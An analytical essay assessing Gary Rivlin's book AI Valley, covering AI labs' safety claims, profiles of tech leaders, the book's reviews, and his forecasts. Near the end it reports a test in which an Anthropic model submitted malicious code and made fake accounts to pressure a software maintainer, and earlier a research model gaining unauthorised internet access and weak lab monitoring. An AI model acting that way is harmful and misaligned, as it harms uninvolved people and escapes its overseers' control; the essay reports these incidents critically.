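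Rivlin writes in his summary that OpenAI released ChatGPT in a hurry because it feared that someone else would get there first. Altman gave a different reason, saying that OpenAI could have built something "jaw-dropping" in private, but that this would not have made it a very good neighbour. The argument is that people need time to adapt, and that it is better for them to encounter AI's faults while the systems are still weak. Rivlin largely accepts this, writing that an early and "relatively tame" release forced society to start thinking about the risks.

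Rivlin's own account reveals a weakness in this argument. An early release helps people prepare only if it doesn't also bring dangerous systems closer, but ChatGPT attracted rivals and huge sums of money, which sped up work on stronger models. It is also hard to see the launch as a careful plan to prepare society if Altman did not tell his own board about it.

OpenAI's leaders had another defence, which is harder to test. If only the leading lab can make AI safe, then everything that keeps it in the lead counts as safety work, including raising money. In the July 2017 email, Sutskever listed what the company needed to build safe AGI: the best results in the field every year, more chips, more staff and an overwhelming advantage in hardware. Nothing on the list was a safety measure. Brockman was more cautious in January 2018, writing that OpenAI should not "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire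 race". In the same email he predicted that OpenAI would solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. Three years later, OpenAI had not done so and was selling access to its models.

### Inflection and Anthropic

Inflection was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance that purpose against the shareholders' financial interests, but it doesn't specify how much weight the purpose should get, and only shareholders can sue to enforce the requirement. Suleyman also presented Pi's narrow abilities as a safety feature. Inflection may have lost users because of these limits, which would count as putting safety ahead of money, but a chatbot designed for sympathetic conversation didn't need to write code. When most of the staff left for Microsoft, Inflection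 kept its charter but lost the people who were supposed to carry out its purpose. It gave up its independence mainly because of the cost of compute, and no known decision shows it trading safety for profit.

Anthropic is a more important test of the claim, but Rivlin's summary does not discuss it in relation to safety. His page for the book lists Hoffman, Musk, Gates, Zuckerberg and Altman among the "boldfaced names" but none of Anthropic's founders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been vice-president of research at OpenAI, where he helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to his host at the Council on Foreign Relations. He and his co-founders left in late 2020 over concerns about safety, according to To Vima, but also after disputes over power and credit. They too set up a public benefit corporation. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* describes a continuing disagreement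 between the two labs' leaders about how to balance safety against speed.

In early 2026 Anthropic faced a choice similar to the one DeepMind's founders had faced. It refused to let the American military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with defence contractors, while OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon. Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, treated the quarrel as a sign of wider trouble with AI safety. Anthropic had put limits on weapons and surveillance, two of Rivlin's main concerns, ahead of keeping a customer, which it could afford to do because most of its money came from businesses.

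### What the labs have done since

OpenAI removed the profit cap in October 2025, when it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 per cent of the shares and the power to appoint directors. Delaware's attorney general allowed the change on several conditions. One is that directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security. OpenAI removed a limit on profit after it became inconvenient, which is what we would expect if Rivlin is right. The safety condition is stricter than the ordinary law on public benefit corporations, but it will matter only if directors can overrule the management, which their predecessors could not do in 2023.

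A year later OpenAI did give up training and evaluation time for safety. From 20 September to 1 October 2026 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the changes OpenAI then made. The strongest models now train with no live internet connection, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for its next use. Staff must pass a review before moving a model from research to internal use, and again before releasing it.

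Eleven idle days are expensive for a company with OpenAI's computing bills, and they don't fit well with the claim that safety came a "distant" second, although the pause followed a containment failure. Safety cases could be more useful, because they require the people who want to go ahead to justify it. But reviewers who also work for the company have the same financial reasons to say yes.

Anthropic's record looks less reassuring on the danger that Rivlin considers remote. In October 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody had given them. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of its safeguards. METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and thought the company's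 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had given METR material that it withheld from the public, which a company concerned only with sales would have avoided, but its products had advanced faster than its ability to show that they were safe.

Rivlin was too pessimistic about regulation when he told *Fresh Air* in March 2025 that he expected little of it over the next four years. He was largely right about Washington at first, but several states passed laws. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and gives them 72 hours to report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier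 AI* (July 2026).

These laws resemble the gentle rules that Rivlin wanted, though the audits go further. The laws also reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful, because a lab's largest American competitors must meet the same requirements. But the penalties are small. New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, and Anthropic took in about that much every sixteen minutes in the first half of 2026.

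## The book's judgments of the leaders, and the critics' judgment of the book

Rivlin presents much of his argument through portraits of people. He told Digital Disruption that he looks for characters who are "almost emblematic", such as someone trying to cash in on AI, because a chapter on each issue would be dull. In his excerpts and interviews, he mostly praises these people for their business skill, which is different from handling a dangerous technology carefully.

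### Hoffman and Suleyman

Rivlin calls Hoffman "Silicon Valley's philosopher-king". Poole (2025) quotes the phrase in *Is AI a saviour or a demon?*, a review for Spear's, a British magazine about wealth. The excerpt in Bloomberg Law calls him "perhaps the best-connected person in Silicon Valley". There is good evidence for his connections. He helped bring Gates and Schmidt into Inflection, and Altman called him when OpenAI was short of money. He also has a philosophy degree from Oxford and has written a book about AI's benefits.

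Hoffman's record on safety is thinner. He was both a backer of OpenAI and, as a board member from 2018 until March 2023, one of the people supposed to oversee it. ChatGPT came out during those years, and Toner has said that the board had no advance notice.

The same excerpt describes Suleyman as "a star in his own right", and Rivlin told Digital Disruption that he was "a great CEO". Suleyman was a great fundraiser and recruiter, raising about $1.5 billion in some fifteen months and hiring some of the best researchers in the field, but few people chose Pi. His earlier record as a manager was also mixed. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that DeepMind had taken away most of his management duties in 2019 after staff complained of bullying, and he apologised for driving people too hard.

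Rivlin includes some sharp criticism of how Suleyman left Inflection, but in a passage from the book on his website, he attributes it to unnamed people online. The passage lists the usual ways for a chief executive to leave: the board forces them out, they choose a successor (as Hoffman did at LinkedIn), or they look for a soft landing when the company is failing. Rivlin then writes that people on social media had "never seen a founder leave a startup quite like this".

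### Altman, Nadella, Musk and Hassabis

Rivlin is kinder to Altman on safety than the evidence supports. In his summary of the book, he gives Altman's reason for releasing ChatGPT early and largely agrees with it. He also reminded Digital Disruption that in the spring of 2023 Altman told the Senate he had fears about AI and wanted regulation, including an agency like the one for nuclear power. Rivlin said the technology companies then let trust and safety take "a backseat" to winning the race, but he didn't say whether Altman had been sincere. In May 2025 Altman told senators it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a company released a powerful model, which is roughly what he had asked for two years earlier.

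Poole reports that Rivlin praises Nadella for turning Microsoft around and making it a leader in cloud computing and, through its partnership with OpenAI, in AI. A reader on Goodreads complained of "Microsoft worship" and called Copilot a poor product. Copilot's small audience since then supports the reader's criticism, although Microsoft's 27 per cent stake in OpenAI is a very good return on Nadella's decision to back the company. None of this is evidence about how Nadella handled safety.

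Poole sees Musk as the villain, but one with only "a walk-on part", who comes into rooms and disrupts things. Poole found little about Musk's AI company, xAI, or about Meta's Llama models. Both omissions weaken the book's argument about cost. Rivlin told Digital Disruption that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had together raised almost $100 billion, so xAI was another start-up that could raise the money. Meta let other companies download Llama and build on it, so start-ups could avoid training a model from scratch.

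Of the leaders, Hassabis comes off worst in the book, with the least justification. Rivlin calls him "snide" for questioning Suleyman's skills. Poole, who considers Hassabis "a real genius of the field", points out that Suleyman is not widely thought to have contributed much to DeepMind's technical work. If so, Hassabis had a point, even if he made it unpleasantly. Rivlin's access came through Suleyman's business partner, and this is the clearest case in which that access may have affected his judgment. Rivlin also missed a good example of the benefits to science that make him an optimist. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for using AI to predict the shapes of proteins, but Poole says the book doesn't follow that work.

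### Money, politics and five men in a room

Rivlin was much harsher about technology's leaders in interviews after Trump returned to office. When asked on *Fresh Air* in March 2025 whether a technology elite was using Trump to reshape society, he said, "In a word, yes." He described a movement of accelerationists, much like Hoffman's zoomers, who often use competition with China to justify going faster. He thought their real aim was to make billions or trillions of dollars. He said that Musk, Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, were "cozying up to Trump", and that a few million dollars was a cheap price for a friend in the White House.

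Musk paid more. Rivlin later told Digital Disruption that Musk had spent about $250 million on the 2024 election and that the cryptocurrency industry had spent about $200 million. Rivlin was wondering whether this spending could be the subject of a book.

Hoffman was missing from the list, although he also mixed business and politics. In July 2024 he, a large donor to the Democrats, said on CNN that he hoped Kamala Harris would replace Lina Khan as head of the Federal Trade Commission. A month earlier, the press had reported that the commission was investigating Microsoft's deal with his company, Inflection. He may have had other reasons for wanting Khan to go, but he had an obvious interest in the outcome.

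Rivlin's broader complaint is about how Silicon Valley makes decisions. He told *Fresh Air* that its habit is to put five smart guys in a room, "and they're almost always guys", and let them work it out. He said this had gone badly with social networks, and that AI was more powerful. He was pleased to find philosophers, linguists and neuroscientists working on AI, and wanted historians and sociologists too. A wider range of experts might notice more kinds of harm, but hiring them won't reduce executives' power if the same few executives still make the final decision.

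### Few reviews, and some borrowed praise

*AI Valley* got plenty of airtime but few professional reviews. Rivlin appeared on *Fresh Air*, CBS Mornings, KQED and several other programmes, but his page for the book lists only two reviews. One, from India, calls it a "page turning thriller". In the other, Lee Hyang Hwi of the Korean business newspaper Maekyung calls it "a masterpiece" that vividly shows how Silicon Valley's AI companies fit together. Poole's more critical review is not on the page. Rivlin's page for *Katrina* (2015) lists thirteen reviews, including a starred one from the trade magazine Kirkus, which does not appear to have reviewed *AI Valley*.

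The strongest praise from someone who knows the subject comes from Steven Levy, who has written books on hackers and Facebook. He called the book "a ripping read for humans" and joked that chatbots would eagerly consume it too. His comment is an endorsement, which publishers usually collect from other writers before a book comes out, so it carries less weight than an independent review.

Some of the other praise was for different books. A German bookseller's page for *AI Valley* carries these lines from leading American publications:

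- The *Wall Street Journal*'s line about Rivlin's "genuine gift for storytelling" comes from Katherine Mangu-Ward's review of his 2010 book about lending to the poor, as Rivlin's page for *Broke, USA* shows.
- *Fast Company*'s "Gary Rivlin rivets readers" is from David Lidsky's review of the same book.
- The *New York Times Book Review*'s line about his "acute sensitivity to absurdity" is from Nathaniel Rich's review of *Katrina* in August 2015.

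The bookseller also quotes the *Boston Globe* without saying which book the newspaper was reviewing. Publishers often reuse praise like this, and all of these quotes are about Rivlin's skill as a writer. But the *Wall Street Journal* wrote that he brings this gift "to his subject", and anyone who reads that line beside a description of *AI Valley* will assume the subject is AI. Rivlin's own page for the book also uses the line.

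Ordinary readers liked the book and found it clear and entertaining. On Goodreads, 239 of 307 ratings were four or five stars, although some reviewers had received free advance copies. People who already followed AI said they learned little, and several wanted more about how the technology works. One called it "a book-length magazine article". Another listed misprints on pages 185 and 238, which may have occurred because Rivlin wanted to publish quickly.

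### Is the book too kind to Hoffman?

Poole wrote that the book "sometimes reads like a hagiography of Hoffman". He conceded that Hoffman seems affable and intelligent, and that people who enjoy stories about venture capital will like the detail. A Goodreads reader worried that Rivlin was "too forgiving" because Hoffman and Suleyman had given him access. Two others, one writing in Vietnamese, separately proposed retitling the book after the pair's failure.

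Rivlin's reason for choosing one well-connected character is a good answer to the complaint that there is too much Hoffman, but not to the complaint that Rivlin is too kind to him. A reporter can follow someone through a book and still ask what he did as an OpenAI director, or how he handled being on both sides of the Microsoft deal. In the published excerpts, Hoffman mostly rescues people and worries about his company, which suggests that Poole was right about the tone.

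Poole's other main objection, that the book suffers because Inflection was no turning point for the industry, is less convincing. It is awkward for a story when the main characters don't change the outcome, but most start-ups fail, and a book about OpenAI alone would have made the boom look easier to join than it was. Inflection's failure also limits how flattering the portrait can be, because Hoffman lost despite having more money and better contacts than almost any other founder.

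Two other books from 2025 show what writers with different access could produce. Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, persuaded a reluctant Altman to give her interviews for *The Optimist*. According to a Goodreads reviewer, Altman did not speak to Rivlin. Hagey also had sources inside OpenAI. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a DeepLearning.AI article about an excerpt from her book, describes the accusations and shifting alliances behind Altman's dismissal. In Hagey's account, Sutskever and Mira Murati, another senior executive, gave the directors evidence against him. Karen Hao wrote *Empire of AI* without OpenAI's cooperation. She interviewed about 260 people, more than 90 of them current or former OpenAI staff, and met workers in Kenya who had labelled disturbing text for the company. Her book is much stronger on the people harmed by AI, and Hagey's is better on Altman. Rivlin's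 advantage is that he could watch Inflection from the inside as it failed.

### Do the models understand anything?

Rivlin's judgments of the technology have aged less well than his reporting. He told *Fresh Air* that AI "seems to know everything, but it doesn't understand a thing", and he told Digital Disruption that chatbots know what adults know but lack the common sense of a five-year-old. But he also said in the *Fresh Air* interview that the models "have deep understanding in a vast array of domains", so he seems to have been undecided.

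Rivlin's own book contains evidence against the harsher view. He describes an evening at Gates's house in September 2022, when about thirty people from Microsoft and OpenAI watched a model take the Advanced Placement biology exam, a test for American school pupils seeking university credit. Gates had set the challenge a few months earlier, choosing biology because candidates have to analyse and combine facts as well as remember them. He expected success to take years, but the model got the top mark of five.

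By late 2026 the claim was plainly wrong about what models can do. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also exists in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A system that only repeated words could not write a long, correct proof that nobody had written before. People can still argue about whether a model understands the proof as a mathematician does, but the answer has little bearing on what the models can be trusted to do.

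Rivlin also said that AI writing is "derivative by definition", because the models look for patterns in what people have already written. In November 2026 the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster way to find the cheapest set of links that connects a network, which had been an open problem for decades. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI".

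Rivlin's view of judgment was better supported. He told Digital Disruption that AI could search vast amounts of data for a journalist, but a human had to see where the story was. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings, which is close to the weakness Rivlin described.

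Rivlin didn't want autonomous AI "anytime soon" because he thought the models understood too little to act alone. Events have supported his caution, but for a different reason. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the person who ran it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that the institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. More knowledge would not have fixed the problem, because the model attacked just as often despite being told this, and when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

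### How fast?

In his early 2025 summary of the book, Rivlin predicted that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, would not be booking flights or managing calendars by the end of the year. He also predicted that AI would not remake the workplace within twelve months or revolutionise the world within two years, but that in ten or fifteen years it would change medicine, education and scientific research.

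The forecast about flights was right about people's habits but wrong about the technology. In July 2025 OpenAI released an agent that could navigate a travel website and ask the user's permission before paying. Most travellers still booked for themselves. Rivlin had also told Digital Disruption that agents made poor assistants because they retained little about a user between sessions. OpenAI had begun to fix this in April 2025, when it let ChatGPT draw on a paying user's past conversations.

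The two years run until early 2027, and evidence from the wider economy so far supports his forecast. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". But research has moved much faster than Rivlin expected. Mathematics and theoretical computer science changed within two years of his forecast, though he had allowed at least ten.

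Rivlin based his timetable on the internet. Paul Saffo, a forecaster he interviewed in the mid-1990s, had told him that people overestimate what a new technology will do in the short term and underestimate it in the long term. The internet then took fifteen or twenty years to become central to people's lives. But that depended on cables, cheap computers and phones becoming widespread, and AI could use all of these from the start. Rivlin saw part of the problem, warning on *Fresh Air* that AI was improving so fast that predictions were "perilous".

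Medicine may follow his timetable more closely, because hospitals change slowly even when the technology is ready. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a Microsoft study in which an AI system and general physicians worked through very hard simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests. The AI was right 83 per cent of the time, against 36 per cent for the physicians, who could look things up. A hospital would still need to test such a system on real patients, decide who is responsible for its mistakes and persuade doctors to use it. Rivlin wants AI to provide a second opinion, with a doctor still reading the scans.
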